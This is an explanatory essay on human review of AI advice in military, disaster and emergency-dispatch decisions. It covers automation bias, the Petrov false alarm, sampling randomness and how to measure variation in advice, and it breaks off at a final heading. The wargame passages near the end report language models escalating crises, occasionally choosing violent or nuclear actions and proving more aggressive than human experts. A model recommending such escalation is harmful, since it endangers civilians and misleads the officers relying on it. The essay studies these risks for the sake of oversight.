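# Human review of AI advice in crisis decisions, and what users must understand about randomness and error

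## Crisis decisions and the person who reviews the AI

In human review of AI advice, a person checks an AI system's output before anyone acts on it. Armed forces, disaster agencies and emergency services now use AI systems to inform life-and-death decisions. Some of these systems sort images or forecast river levels. Others are large language models, programs that learn from enormous quantities of text and write an answer one likely word after another. Both kinds can produce false answers that look just like true ones, and a language model can also give different answers to the same question. Organisations usually respond by requiring a human reviewer to approve the output before anyone may act on it.

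### Four features of a crisis decision

A crisis decision is a choice someone must make quickly, with incomplete information and few past cases to learn from, when a mistake would cause severe and often irreversible harm.

The time available for a decision depends on the setting. Operators on 911, the US emergency number, have seconds. Milwaukee's benchmark is to answer 90% of calls within 15 seconds, according to Urban Milwaukee's *Milwaukee Infusing AI Into 911 Emergency Calls* (2026). An official deciding whether to evacuate a valley may see a flood coming days ahead, but the order is useful only while the roads are dry. In war, much of the pressure comes from the number of decisions. American forces struck more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours of Operation Epic Fury, the campaign against Iran that began in late February 2026, according to Newsmax's *AI at War* (2026). One person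 approving those targets one by one would have had less than a minute and a half for each.

One of the buildings hit that day was a school. Investigators found that somebody had missed an intelligence analyst's note about it and that the military's systems did not exchange data, according to a Los Angeles Times report relayed in The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets*. The strike killed an estimated 120 children by that account, and 168 by Iran's. The information existed but did not reach the people who needed it, and no later correction could help the dead. People who order evacuations or dispatch ambulances also work with incomplete information and can make mistakes that cannot be undone. An official does not know where the wind will push a fire overnight, and people cannot recover the time they lose to a late evacuation order. A dispatcher knows only what a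 frightened caller manages to describe, and a patient whose heart has stopped cannot wait for a second ambulance if the first went to the wrong address.

The shortage of past cases is clearest in a nuclear confrontation, where no country has ever tested its warning system on a real missile attack. Disasters are more common, but they differ from one another. *AI-based Approach in Early Warning Systems* (Shaik, Demil and Oussalah, 2025) contrasts the 2008 Wenchuan earthquake in China, which set off landslides and debris flows, with the 2011 earthquake in Japan, which brought a tsunami and then a nuclear accident. In dispatch, a city can record a hundred thousand calls a year, but most are routine, and a system learns very little about a chemical leak from records of noise complaints.

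### What AI does in each setting

In crisis decisions, AI systems summarise documents and calls, classify images and messages, forecast what will happen, and recommend what to do. These tasks differ in what a reviewer can check the output against. A reviewer can compare a summary or classification with the source material, but can't check a forecast against the outcome until the outcome is known. A recommendation can only be weighed against alternatives, which the screen may not show.

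Military use is by far the largest of the three. The Pentagon launched Project Maven in 2017 to help analysts search drone footage. ExecutiveGov's *Cameron Stanley* (2026) describes its successor, the Maven Smart System, which gathers sensor and intelligence feeds in one interface where users identify targets and weigh ways to respond. Users can also ask it questions in ordinary language. In *More than 100K personnel use Maven Smart System*, Harper (2026) quotes one Pentagon official who put the number of users at about 50,000 in January and over 100,000 by September, and another who credited the system with helping to strike 13,000 targets in 38 days. Those figures measure speed and reach, and neither official gave an error rate. The next step is software that proposes more by itself. Tucker (2026) reported on one such tool in June in *Agentic-AI tool aims to give US commanders new target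 options ‘within seconds’*. China wants similar systems. *China’s Military AI Wish List* (Probasco, Bresnick and McFaul, 2026) examined thousands of Chinese military requests for proposals from 2023 and 2024 that cover command, intelligence and targeting, though requests show only what a buyer wants.

Disaster agencies rely on AI most for forecasting. The Global Flood Awareness System, a joint European service, issues daily flood forecasts up to 30 days ahead, and its counterpart for forest fires publishes daily estimates of fire danger. Shaik and colleagues describe both as combining physical models and satellite data with AI techniques. Both inform authorities, who make the decisions. AI has also been used to classify information. *Human-AI Use Patterns for Decision-Making in Disaster Scenarios* (Domfeh and Dancy, 2025) reviews 51 studies, including one of AIDR, a platform that sorts social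 media messages after a disaster using examples labeled by volunteers. After an earthquake in Pakistan, AIDR had an 80% chance of ranking a relevant message above an irrelevant one, compared with 50% for a coin toss. The review also covers DisasterResponseGPT, a language model supplied with response guidelines that drafts action plans within seconds for people to validate. Several of the other systems in the review are conceptual frameworks, so there is less evidence of live use in disaster response than in the military case.

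Emergency dispatch centres have mostly used AI in supporting roles. Carey (2026), in *Survey*, reported that 42% of American 911 centres were using, piloting or evaluating AI, a figure that includes centres only considering it. The 740 professionals surveyed wanted it to begin with transcription, translation and non-emergency calls. Milwaukee uses AI to train operators and grade their recorded calls, but not on live calls. Seattle's fire department used software to analyse medical 911 calls for more than two years without telling the public, according to EMS1's *Report finds Seattle 911 EMS calls monitored by AI without public disclosure* (2026). Some agencies also use AI to answer calls. In Sparks, Nevada, an AI assistant took about 1,500 calls on the police department's non-emergency number in its first two weeks, after four months of testing its rules for transferring calls, according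 to Police1's *How AI is helping a Nevada police department reduce non-emergency dispatch calls*.

### In the loop, on the loop, or neither

A decision support system is software that informs or recommends a decision but does not carry it out. Palantir, which supplies Maven's software, places its product in this category, maintaining that people remain responsible for choosing and approving targets, according to tportal's *Pentagon prelomio*, a Croatian report from March 2026.

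A human is in the loop when a person must approve an AI output before it is acted on. A human is on the loop when the system acts by itself while a person watches and can stop it, as with a ship's gun that fires at incoming missiles unless an officer halts it. A fully automated system acts without a person approving or supervising it. Supervision can amount to full automation in practice, because an officer who needs ten seconds to understand what the gun is doing cannot stop a shot that takes two.

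Since March 2026, an AI service has answered the San Diego County sheriff's non-emergency number, which takes 1,200 to 1,800 calls a day, and has transferred emergencies to 911 operators, according to Police1's *How San Diego County uses AI to answer non-emergency calls*. No reviewer approves each transfer beforehand. Even this ordinary service can make a crisis decision, because it can mistake an emergency for a non-emergency before any dispatcher has heard the caller.

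Governments say they want humans involved in the gravest decisions. In 2024 the United States and China jointly stated that AI should not have authority to launch nuclear weapons, and legislators have begun to write human oversight of AI into law. But requiring a person's approval doesn't specify what that person must do before approving.

Suppose an emergency doctor sees "low priority" beside a patient's name and approves it with a click. A colleague who examines the patient and decides on a priority before looking at the screen has their own judgement to compare with the output. The record shows the same click in both cases. Lavender, a system that picked out suspected Hamas members as targets in Gaza, formally had a human in the loop. Keating (2026), in *Human oversight won’t solve AI warfare’s risks*, cites reporting by the Israeli outlet +972 Magazine that soldiers often acted as a "rubber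 stamp" for the system, despite evidence that it erred in as many as one case in ten.

Time explains part of the difference. Domfeh and Dancy describe an experiment in which people saw incorrect AI predictions and could reject them. People disagreed with the wrong prediction 48% of the time when they had 10 seconds to decide, and 67% of the time when they had 25 seconds. Even with the extra time, they accepted about a third of the wrong predictions, so haste cannot be the whole explanation. Another possible cause is automation bias, the tendency to follow an automated system even when available evidence contradicts it.

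### Variation is not error

A reviewer also needs to know what sort of fault to look for, and it is easy to confuse variation with error. Suppose a dispatcher asks a language model twice where to send a patient with burns. The first answer is the university hospital and the second is the county hospital. Both answers are right, because each hospital has a free burns bed and is eleven minutes away.

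Suppose that routing software has an old map that shows a closed bridge as open. It will give the ambulance the same wrong route over that bridge every time anyone asks.

Asking an AI the same question again can show whether its answers vary. Some variation is harmless, but if one answer lists a penicillin allergy and the next, based on the same patient's record, denies it, at least one of them is false. Repetition can therefore expose some errors, but consistent answers can still be wrong. If the map an AI uses doesn't show that a bridge is closed, asking again won't reveal the closure, and the dispatcher needs another source.

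Experience with human colleagues is a poor guide to either problem. Schneier and Sanders (2025) point out in *AI Mistakes Are Very Different from Human Mistakes* that people tend to err at the edges of their knowledge, make several mistakes in the same area, and often admit that they do not know. They say that language models make errors on easy and hard questions alike, state falsehoods as confidently as truths, and can give a wildly different reply when a question is reworded slightly. A reviewer therefore should not judge an answer by how confident it sounds. The essay dates from January 2025 and gives no error rate, so it does not show how often current models fail.

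### The Petrov case

Keating suggests that when people picture a human in the loop, they picture someone like Stanislav Petrov. Shortly after midnight on 26 September 1983, Petrov, a Soviet lieutenant colonel, was commanding a bunker near Moscow that received signals from the country's early-warning satellites. A siren sounded and a screen displayed the word "launch". The system rated the alert's reliability as "highest", then reported four more launches. Petrov had about ten minutes to decide whether the attack was real, according to Russia Matters' *Nuclear Near Miss* (2018). He told the BBC (*Stanislav Petrov*, 2013) that he telephoned army headquarters and reported a malfunction. When nothing had exploded about 23 minutes later, he knew he had been right. He never claimed to have been sure when he made the call, and thirty years later he put the odds that the attack was real at 50-50.

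The likely cause was sunlight. In *False alarm, nuclear danger*, Forden, Podvig and Postol (2000) reconstructed how the sun, the satellite and an American missile base in Montana lined up near the autumn equinox, so that high clouds above the base reflected sunlight toward the satellite. As one cloud after another caught the light, the system registered one launch after another. As with the closed bridge, the five alerts looked like five pieces of evidence but had one cause, and more data from the same satellite at the same moment would only have added more alerts. The Soviet remedy was apparently a satellite in a different orbit that could view the same bases from another angle.

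Petrov saw through the alert partly because he had knowledge that did not come from it. He spent most of his working time fine-tuning the alert software, which had gone into service less than a year earlier, before it was fully ready. Radar operators, who watched by other means, told him they had registered nothing. His training had also taught him to expect an attack with hundreds of missiles, not five, as Korducki (2025) recounts in *The Man Who Helped Avert Nuclear Armageddon*. The clarity of the alert bothered him too, because a target had to pass 28 or 29 checks and he was not sure one could do so under those conditions.

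He also had some authority to wait. The decision was his, and no rule limited how long he could think. This advantage was less secure than the others, because he was under instructions to go by the computer readout and he disobeyed them. He believed that the career soldiers among his colleagues would have passed the alarm on.

The popular story that one man prevented a nuclear war is overstated. Pavel Podvig, a co-author of the sunlight analysis, told Korducki that alerts moved up the chain of command automatically, that several higher centers stood between Petrov and any launch, and that Soviet leaders would have fired only after nuclear explosions on their own soil. False alarms were fairly common, and there were procedures for checking them. *Alert showed 5 US nukes inbound* (Sweeney, 2022) describes an American false alarm in 1979 that warned of 2,200 incoming missiles until radar and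 satellite reports showed it was false. I find the corrected story more useful than the popular one for anyone designing a review.

 Petrov was one check among several, and the others did not depend on his nerve.

Many reviewers of AI advice have less to work with. A commander who approves a proposed target has probably not worked on the software, and may see only the evidence that the same software gathered. The proposal may show no sign of a problem, and another is already waiting for review. *Flawed AI-linked intel almost led US to board China ship* (The Straits Times, 2026) describes how American forces prepared to board a Chinese ship in 2026, acting on an intelligence report that looked routine but was false.

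### The order of the work

An organisation that wants to give its reviewers Petrov's advantages by design has to work in a particular order. It has to understand why the output varies before it can measure the variation sensibly, and it has to estimate error separately, because a stable system can be wrong every time. Each finding then needs to keep its sources attached as it passes between people, so that the reviewer can consult something besides the output. It also needs a statement of uncertainty that the reviewer can read in the time available. Preparing reviewers is worthwhile only after these steps, since training cannot supply evidence missing from the screen. The organisation then has to settle who decides, in what order they see the evidence and the advice, how long they have, and what happens if they refuse. Finally, it has to test the reviewers by showing them known mistakes and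 counting how many they catch.

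## Why the same question can get different answers

A language model builds an answer one small piece of text at a time, and most systems pick each piece partly at random. Two people who send the same question can therefore get different answers. An operator can switch the random choice off, but rounding in the computer's arithmetic can still change the text. An answer can also change for reasons other than chance, such as when someone rewords the question or the provider replaces the model.

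### Scores, probabilities and a random draw

Suppose a naval staff asks a model what to do about a suspicious cargo ship. The model has written "The patrol should" and has to continue the sentence.

A language model writes its answer one token at a time. A token is a word, part of a word or a punctuation mark, and the model chooses from a fixed vocabulary of tens or hundreds of thousands of them. *The Token Not Taken* (Hydari and Iqbal, 2026) describes this process as a loop. The model takes in all the text so far, including the question and any attached documents, and computes a score for every token in the vocabulary. Software then converts the scores into probabilities, draws one token at random according to those probabilities and adds it to the text. The loop repeats with the longer text until the answer is complete.

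The softmax function converts the scores into probabilities:

$$p_i = \frac{e^{z_i/T}}{\sum_j e^{z_j/T}}$$

Here $z_i$ is the score of token $i$, $p_i$ is its probability, $e$ is about 2.718, and $T$ is the temperature, which controls how often the model picks a token other than the most likely one. The denominator sums over every token in the vocabulary, so the probabilities add up to 1.

Suppose only two tokens have scores high enough to matter, "board" with 2.0 and "wait" with 1.0. At a temperature of 1, the probability of "board" is $e^{2}/(e^{2}+e^{1}) = 7.39/10.11 = 0.73$. The computer then draws a random number between 0 and 1, and the patrol gets the answer "board" if the number is below 0.73 and "wait" otherwise.

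A temperature of 0.5 doubles both scores before the conversion, which widens the gap between them and raises the probability of "board" to 0.88. The formula divides by the temperature, so it is undefined at 0. At that setting, software skips the draw and takes the token with the highest score, a method called greedy decoding.

| Temperature | Probability of "board" | Probability of "wait" | Chance that ten runs all choose "board" |
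|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.00 | 0.00 | 100%, in theory |
| 0.5 | 0.88 | 0.12 | 28% |
| 1 | 0.73 | 0.27 | 4% |
| 2 | 0.62 | 0.38 | 1% |

At a temperature of 1, a staff officer who asks ten times will almost certainly see both recommendations. One who asks only twice will get matching answers 61% of the time, so a single repetition is a weak test of consistency. The figure of 0.73 measures only how often this model continues this text with "board", not the probability that boarding the ship is right.

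Operators can also shorten the list of candidates before the draw. With top-p sampling, the software keeps only the most likely tokens, adding them in order until their probabilities reach a chosen total. If that total is 0.7, "board" reaches it alone, so "wait" never appears, even at a temperature of 1. A reviewer who knows only the temperature may therefore expect more variety than the system can produce.

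The draw comes from a pseudo-random number generator, a program that turns a starting number, called the seed, into a sequence that looks random. The same seed gives the same sequence. Hydari and Iqbal stress that this kind of random process is repeatable in principle, provided the model, text, software and scores are exactly the same.

### How one word steers a recommendation

Once the word "board" is in the text, the model computes every later score from a text that already recommends boarding. Likely continuations include instructions for the boarding party and reasons to act, such as "before the ship reaches port, because its route matches earlier smuggling runs". After "wait", they include reasons to delay, such as "until a second source confirms the cargo, because the report rests on one informant". Both paragraphs can sound equally well argued. A reviewer who sees only the first cannot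 tell from its reasons that a random draw of 0.74 instead of 0.72 would have produced the second.

Some models write out their reasoning before they answer. This reasoning is also a sequence of tokens, as Hydari and Iqbal point out, and random draws can vary it. The draw that determines the recommendation may therefore come long before the model states it.

Even if the most likely token had a 99% chance at every step, a 200-token answer would use the most likely token throughout in only 13% of runs. Differences in wording are therefore normal, and they usually matter much less than differences in what the answers tell people to do, which reviewers should compare.

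Small differences in text have larger effects when software acts on it. An AI agent is a system that uses a language model to plan and carry out several steps, such as searching a database and reading the results, before it reports back. Hydari and Iqbal give the example of an agent that writes a database search. One version retrieves records marked "active", and another retrieves records marked "active" or "pending". The two versions differ by a few tokens but return different records. If an agent searched a list of evacuation shelters this way, one run could count beds in buildings that had not opened yet, and every later step would depend on that count.

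### Why temperature zero does not guarantee the same text

Even with greedy decoding, which removes the random draw, the same question often gets different answers because of how computers add.

A computer stores a floating-point number with a limited number of digits and rounds off the rest, so the order in which it adds numbers can change the total. For example, a machine that keeps three digits adds 4 to 1,000, gets 1,004 and rounds to 1,000. Adding another 4 gives 1,000 again. If the machine adds the two 4s first, it gets 8, and 1,008 rounds to 1,010. A language model adds up a huge quantity of numbers to produce each score, so adding them in a different order gives slightly different scores.

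A tiny difference can reverse a near-tie between two words, but not a lead of 2.0 to 1.0. In *Give Me FP32 or Give Me Death?*, Yuan, Li and colleagues (2025) show two answers to the same question that split at such a near-tie. In one run, "know" had a probability of 49.75% and "have" 43.91%. In the other, "have" had 46.65% and "know" 46.64%. Greedy decoding picked the more probable word each time, so the rest of each answer was generated from a different text.

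The usual explanation for the change of order is that graphics processors, the chips that run most language models, do thousands of calculations at once and add up the results as they finish. *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, a September 2025 post from the AI company Thinking Machines Lab, argues that this explanation is incomplete. The company's researchers repeated the same large matrix multiplication 1,000 times on a graphics processor and got exactly the same result each time.

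One proposed explanation is batching, in which a server processes requests from many users together because that is faster. The server can split up additions differently for large and small batches, so the rounding in the calculations behind one user's answer can depend on how many other requests it is handling. If the whole set of requests were the same, the server would return the same answers. But each user sees only their own request and can't control the others, so the result looks random.

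Thinking Machines Lab asked a large open model, Qwen3-235B, to "Tell me about Richard Feynman" 1,000 times at temperature 0. It got 80 different answers, the most common of which appeared only 78 times. All 1,000 responses were identical for the first 102 tokens, then 992 said Feynman was born in "Queens, New York" and eight said "New York City". Both are true, and the researchers did not grade how many of the 80 answers differed in substance. The test therefore shows that the text can vary at temperature 0, but not how often the advice would.

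The researchers then rewrote the routines to add numbers in the same order whatever the batch size, a property called batch invariance. All 1,000 answers were then identical, but the software ran more slowly. On a smaller model, 1,000 short answers took 26 seconds with the ordinary software, 55 with the first version of the fix and 42 with an improved version.

Other engineers have since reduced that slowdown. LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025) describes a deterministic mode, built on the same routines, for SGLang, a program for running language models. It also names varying batch size as the largest source of the problem, but it takes that diagnosis from the Thinking Machines post, so it is not independent evidence. Hatta's *Reproducibility is the New Copyleft* (2026) puts the slowdown in SGLang at about 34%, compared with about 62% for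 the improved version of the original fix. It also describes LLM-42, a project that enforces identical output only for the requests that need it. A hospital or command post could use such a method to accept the slowdown only for consequential questions.

### How large the effect is

Yuan and colleagues measured how much rounding can change a model's accuracy. They ran four small open models at temperature 0 on mathematics and programming problems, using 12 set-ups that combined two types of graphics processor, two numbers of processors and three batch sizes. With the 16-bit number format that many systems use, one reasoning model's accuracy on a competition mathematics test had a standard deviation of 9.15 percentage points across the set-ups. That test has only 30 problems, so one changed answer moves the score by more than three points. On MATH500, a larger test that gives a better guide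 to how rounding affects average accuracy, the same model's standard deviation was about one point.

Individual answers vary much more than the averages show, though. On MATH500, more than 90% of the problems produced diverging texts across the 12 set-ups. Switching to a 32-bit format, which keeps more digits, cut that share to 2.2%. On the competition test, the standard deviation of answer length was about 9,000 tokens for models that write out long reasoning, compared with 100 to 200 for ordinary ones. Longer answers have more points at which a near-tie between possible next tokens can flip.

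The 32-bit format doubles memory use and running time. Yuan and colleagues propose storing the model in 16 bits and calculating in 32, which kept divergence below 3.4% and used 34% less memory than the full 32-bit version. They tested models of seven or eight billion parameters, much smaller than the leading commercial ones, and did not test crisis tasks.

In *Beyond Reproducibility*, Fu, Martínez and colleagues (2026) ran questions 50 times on four open models, each time alongside other requests, and measured how much each token's probability changed. About 90% of the probabilities hardly changed. The changes were concentrated among tokens with probabilities between roughly 0.2 and 0.8, and were negligible near 0 and 1.

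The softmax formula explains the pattern. Suppose rounding widens the gap between the scores for "board" and "wait" by 0.1, far more than it normally would. The probability of "board" rises from 0.73 to 0.75. If it had started at 0.99, the same change would have added only 0.001. Rounding therefore matters most when the model has two or more plausible candidates. It also matters at temperatures above 0, because it alters the probabilities before the draw. Fu and colleagues suggest that an engineer could estimate an answer's sensitivity to rounding from the token probabilities of a single run, without repeating the question many times. Two closely matched candidates would produce the same figures whether they were synonyms or "board" and "wait", so someone still has to read the words to see whether the difference matters.

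The two studies differ on how a busy server affects variation. Fu and colleagues found that the probabilities varied more as batches grew, while Yuan and colleagues found more variation with small batches. An organisation that tests its system when the servers are quiet therefore cannot predict whether the answers will vary more or less during an emergency, when the servers are busy.

### Changes that are not random

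A model computes its scores from the exact text it receives, so a change in wording changes the scores. Suppose the staff officer replaces "What should the patrol do?" with "Is there any reason not to board?" The new question draws attention to objections, and the score for "board" might fall from 2.0 to 1.2 while the score for "wait" rises from 1.0 to 1.6. At temperature 0, the model would always recommend boarding in reply to the first question and waiting in reply to the second. Because repeating either question would produce the same recommendation, the officer has to vary the wording to find this kind of instability.

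The order of attached documents can affect the answer for the same reason. Three reports in a different order make a different text, even though the facts are the same. Joshi, Aggarwal and colleagues (2026) report in *Stochastic CHAOS* that models which look perfectly reliable on standard questions fail substantially more often when someone paraphrases the question, reorders its parts or adds irrelevant material. This matters in a crisis because frightened callers and tired officers do not ask standard questions.

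Many systems also search a collection of documents and add what they find to the question before passing it to the model. If a new report arrives between two identical questions, the model receives two different texts, and the answer may change for a good reason. For example, a recommendation to wait should change once a second source confirms the cargo. The reviewer needs to see which documents the system retrieved each time, because the typed question looks the same.

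Providers can also change the model. Joshi and colleagues note that cloud companies may put a new version behind an unchanged name without telling users. A hospital that tested its triage assistant in March could unknowingly be using a different model in April, and its test results would be for a model it no longer uses.

Agents are subject to all of these causes. Each step depends on the one before, and a changed database, a web page that fails to load or a time limit may lead the agent to take different steps. If each of five steps has a 95% chance of going the usual way, all five will do so in only 77% of runs. Setting a seed does not prevent differences caused by a changed database. Hydari and Iqbal recommend recording the full text sent to the model, every search and its result, and every action, because the final answer alone rarely shows where two runs began to differ.

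### The settings a user can control

Programmers who reach a model through a provider's interface have usually been able to set the temperature and top-p, and sometimes a seed. OpenAI also introduced a "system fingerprint", a code returned with each answer that helps customers notice changes in the system behind it. Even with these controls, OpenAI promised only "mostly consistent" output, according to Joshi and colleagues, who cite the company's 2024 documentation. That documentation is older than the models people use in 2026, which may not accept the same settings. A team should check which settings its exact version accepts, then send one test question many times to see whether they have any effect.

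An organisation that runs a model on its own servers can keep the same version for as long as it likes, choose the number format and install batch-invariant routines. A reviewer who works with a finished product may see none of these settings, so somebody has to record them and tell the reviewer when they change.

### Whether identical answers are desirable

Thinking Machines Lab treats varying output at temperature 0 as a fault that engineers should fix. In crisis work, the best argument for fixing it is that it would help investigations. After a wrong strike or a missed emergency, an investigator wants to run the same input again to confirm that the system produced the recorded advice, and may also want to remove one document to see whether the advice changes. If the output varies by itself, one comparison can't show whether removing the document changed the advice, so the investigator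 needs many runs of each version. Hatta makes a related argument about how companies build models. He writes that nobody can audit a very large model by reading it, so an auditor has to check that the stated inputs produce the stated outputs.

Joshi and colleagues take the opposite view. They argue that a model defines a range of possible answers and that showing only one hides the rest. In the boarding example at temperature 0, a reviewer sees "board" ten times out of ten and may mistake this consistency for certainty, although at temperature 1 the same model would have recommended waiting in more than a quarter of runs. They also warn that testers who look at one fixed answer per question miss rare and dangerous ones. They accept that identical output helps with debugging and some audits.

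Their objection is strongest against testing a system with a single answer, and weaker against a live system with fixed settings that somebody sampled widely beforehand. Rare failures are still hard to find. Chien and Danks (2025), in *Trustworthiness in Stochastic Systems*, imagine a system that produces something unusual once in 10,000 outputs. A user who asked it ten times would have about a one in a thousand chance of noticing.

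An organisation can get varied answers and still be able to reproduce them. It could draw ten answers at a temperature above 0, record the seed for each and run the model with batch-invariant routines. The reviewer might see that seven answers favoured boarding and three favoured waiting, and an investigator could later reproduce all ten. This takes ten times the computing and longer to read, so it suits a decision that can wait an hour better than a 911 call.

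Lowering the temperature reduces variation by making the model give its most likely answer more often, whether that answer is good or bad. If waiting is the right decision, the model in the example gives the wrong advice 73% of the time at temperature 1 and 100% of the time at temperature 0. Chien and Danks add that some variation doesn't matter to the user, as with the two hospitals that each had a free burns bed. They conclude that neither hiding variation nor letting users set their own tolerance for it is enough to justify trust. Their argument is philosophical, and they did not test it on users.

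After training, a user should be able to say these three sentences and explain them:

- "This is one of several answers the system could have given, and getting it twice does not prove it right."
- "Temperature zero makes the answers more alike, but it does not guarantee the same text or make the advice any truer."
- "If the recommendation changes, I check whether the question, the documents or the model changed before I put it down to chance."

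## Measuring how much the advice varies

A team can measure how much a model's advice varies by asking it about the same situation many times and counting how often it recommends each action. The team doesn't need to know how the model works. Interpreting the counts is harder, because a few dozen runs can easily miss a recommendation that the model gives one time in a hundred.

### How to run the test

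Suppose a neighbouring country's patrol boats have seized a fishing vessel, and a naval staff is considering using a language model to suggest responses. The staff fixes the wording of the question, the attached reports, the model version and the settings, which should match those officers will use in a crisis. It then sends the question 20 times, each time in a new conversation so that earlier answers don't influence later ones. If the staff also fixed the random seed, it could get the same answer 20 times and learn nothing about the other answers the model might give.

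Next, the staff sorts the answers by recommended action. "Lodge a formal complaint" and "demand the crew's release through the embassy" both count as a protest, although they share almost no words. Two people should sort the answers separately, using categories they agreed on in advance, and compare results. They also need a rule for mixed advice such as "protest now, and blockade the port if that fails". *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* (Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues, 2026) let models reject a list of options and propose their own. Models that did so tended to combine listed options or attach conditions to them.

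The staff then rewords the question without changing its meaning and repeats the runs. It can also state the same odds as either a 90% chance that the crew survives or a 10% chance that it dies. *Same Probabilities, Different Advice* (2026) applies this idea to 2,880 prompts built from 240 scenarios in fields such as health care and law.

After that, the staff changes details that should not matter, such as the vessel's name or the order of the reports. Someone who knows the subject should decide beforehand which details those are. The vessel's name is probably irrelevant, but its nationality may matter.

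If a model's answer changes when a detail of the case changes, it might have changed anyway. *EQUITRIAGE* (2026), a study of whether a patient's gender affects how urgently models rate emergency cases, checked for this by running 499 cases through one model twice at temperature 0 without changing anything. The urgency level differed in two of them, or 0.4%. A much higher rate after switching the patient's gender would point to gender as the cause. The comparison is approximate because the study ran its main test of that model through a different provider.

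The staff should report the count for each answer, along with the number of runs, the wordings, the model version and the date. An average can hide the answer that matters most. If a protest scores 1, a blockade 2 and a strike 3, then 14 protests, 4 blockades and 2 strikes average 1.4, which is close to the score for a protest even though two of the 20 answers recommended a strike.

### What 20 runs can prove

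Suppose the staff's 20 runs produce those counts. The staff can measure the spread by comparing every answer with every other. Twenty answers make 20 × 19 / 2 = 190 pairs. Both answers are protests in 91 pairs, blockades in 6 and strikes in 1, so 98 pairs agree and 92, or 48%, disagree. Two officers who ask the same question separately therefore have almost an even chance of getting different recommendations.

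This figure treats a protest and a blockade as being as different as a protest and a strike. A reviewer will usually care more about how often the model recommends a strike, and two strikes in 20 runs give only a rough idea of that. With 95% confidence, the true rate lies between about 1% and 32%. If the rate were below 1%, fewer than one in 40 sets of 20 runs would contain two or more strikes, and if it were above 32%, sets with two or fewer would be just as rare.

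Now suppose that none of the 20 answers recommends a strike. If the true rate is $p$, the chance of $n$ runs without a strike is

$$(1-p)^n$$

If the true rate were 14%, the chance of 20 runs without a strike would be about 5%. The staff can therefore rule out rates above 14% with 95% confidence, but not lower rates. The table shows how many runs, all without a strike, they would need to rule out lower rates.

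| True rate of "strike" | Chance that 20 runs show none | Runs without a strike needed to rule out that rate (95% confidence) |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 12% | 29 |
| 5% | 36% | 59 |
| 1% | 82% | 299 |
| 0.1% | 98% | 2,995 |

If no run recommends a strike, dividing 3 by the number of runs gives roughly the highest rate that remains plausible, so 300 such runs rule out rates above about 1%. Showing that the AI can recommend a strike takes much less work, since one run that does so is enough.

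These figures apply only to the wording the staff tested, because different wording gives different probabilities. The staff might get no recommendations to strike in 299 runs of "How should we respond?" and still get them half the time when an angry officer types "How do we make them pay for this?"

To cover more wordings, the staff could collect the questions that officers typed during exercises, draw 299 at random and run each one once. If no answer recommended a strike, the staff could rule out an average rate of 1% across questions of that kind. But if one question in 200 used a rare phrasing that always produced "strike", the sample would contain no such question 22% of the time.

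### The Taiwan Strait study

Several later studies build on a wargame that Rivera and colleagues published in 2024. In that wargame, as Elbaum and Panter describe it in *Managing Escalation in Off-the-Shelf Large Language Models* (2025), one model played all eight countries in a 14-day crisis and chose their actions from a list of 27. Rivera and colleagues tested five models and ran each simulation ten times. All five escalated early on, in no predictable pattern. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) reports that peaceful actions were still more common than escalatory ones, but that most of the models occasionally took violent or nuclear action. Ten runs can show that a model sometimes takes such action, but they are too few to measure how rarely, because even if it never happened in ten runs, the true rate could still be 26%.

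Lamparth and colleagues (2024) compared models with national security experts in a simulated crisis between the United States and China. According to Payne's *AI Arms and Influence* (2026), the models were significantly more aggressive than the experts and highly sensitive to how the scenario was framed.

In both studies, the models chose from a list of actions. *Measuring Free-Form Decision-Making Inconsistency of Language Models in Military Crisis Simulations* (Shrivastava, Hullman and Lamparth, 2024) adapted the US–China wargame so that models could write their advice freely. The researchers described rising tension in the Taiwan Strait and asked each model to recommend a course of action to the American president. They tested Claude 3.5 Sonnet, GPT-3.5 Turbo, GPT-4, GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini at temperature 1. They ran 20 simulations per model, each consisting of 20 answers to the same question.

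To compare the answers automatically, they used BERTScore, a measure of how similar two texts are in meaning. A small language model turns each token of both texts into a list of numbers that reflects its meaning in context. Software then matches each token with the most similar token in the other text and combines the similarities into one score. After rescaling, identical texts score 1 and unrelated ones about 0. The researchers subtracted this score from 1 and averaged the result over all 190 pairs:

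$$\text{inconsistency} = \frac{1}{190}\sum_{i<j}\bigl(1 - B(a_i, a_j)\bigr)$$

Here $a_i$ and $a_j$ are two of the 20 answers and $B$ is their BERTScore. The calculation resembles the pair count for the fishing vessel, except that the two answers in a pair can differ by degrees. The two scales are not comparable, so 48% disagreement is not the same as an inconsistency of 0.48.

To interpret the inconsistency scores, the researchers altered answers to general-knowledge questions in known ways. Replacing words with synonyms gave an average inconsistency of 0.08, restructuring the sentences gave 0.17, and changing the meaning while keeping the wording as similar as possible gave 0.37. They took a score of 0.25 or more as a sign that two answers differed at least partly in meaning.

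All five models' answers varied far more than synonyms or restructured sentences could explain, and GPT-4's varied the most. Answers varied less when the researchers continued the story with an incident in which an American ship misfired and caused Chinese casualties. The researchers suggest that such a specific incident leaves fewer reasonable responses. Replacing the countries' names with colours made no significant difference in most cases.

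These scores measure how much the answers differ, but not whether the difference matters. The researchers print two GPT-4 answers that scored 0.73, as high as the score for the most inconsistent set in the study. One recommends holding talks through the United Nations, strengthening the naval task force's defences, withdrawing a destroyer for repairs and deploying no more troops for now. The other recommends holding a closed session of the UN Security Council, setting up a hotline, spending $200 million to speed up automated defences for the same task force, and allowing non-lethal devices such as flares. A commander would care about the differences, but both answers combine diplomacy with a stronger defence.

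By contrast, texts with similar wording but changed meanings averaged only 0.37, so changing "do not fire" to "fire" in a long plan might barely affect the score. BERTScore can help a team find answers worth comparing, but people still have to sort them by the action they recommend.

To measure the effect of rewording, the researchers wrote 20 versions of the question with the same meaning and ran each one at temperature 0. The answers varied about as much as answers to a single version at temperature 0.2, and GPT-4's varied less than that. These results are more modest than the abstract might suggest. It states that equivalent versions of a question can cause more inconsistency than random sampling does, which could be misread to mean that rephrasing matters more than temperature.

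The advice became as inconsistent as it was at higher temperatures (around 0.6 to 0.8 for most models) only when the researchers changed the crisis, the model's role or the country making the decision. Those changes go well beyond rewording. The researchers assumed that the right advice would stay the same, but they acknowledge that it may not, and advice that suits one country may not suit another. Rewording is still worth testing, because even the answers to equivalent questions differed more than the researchers would expect of texts with the same meaning.

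### Deadlines, instructions and civilian targets

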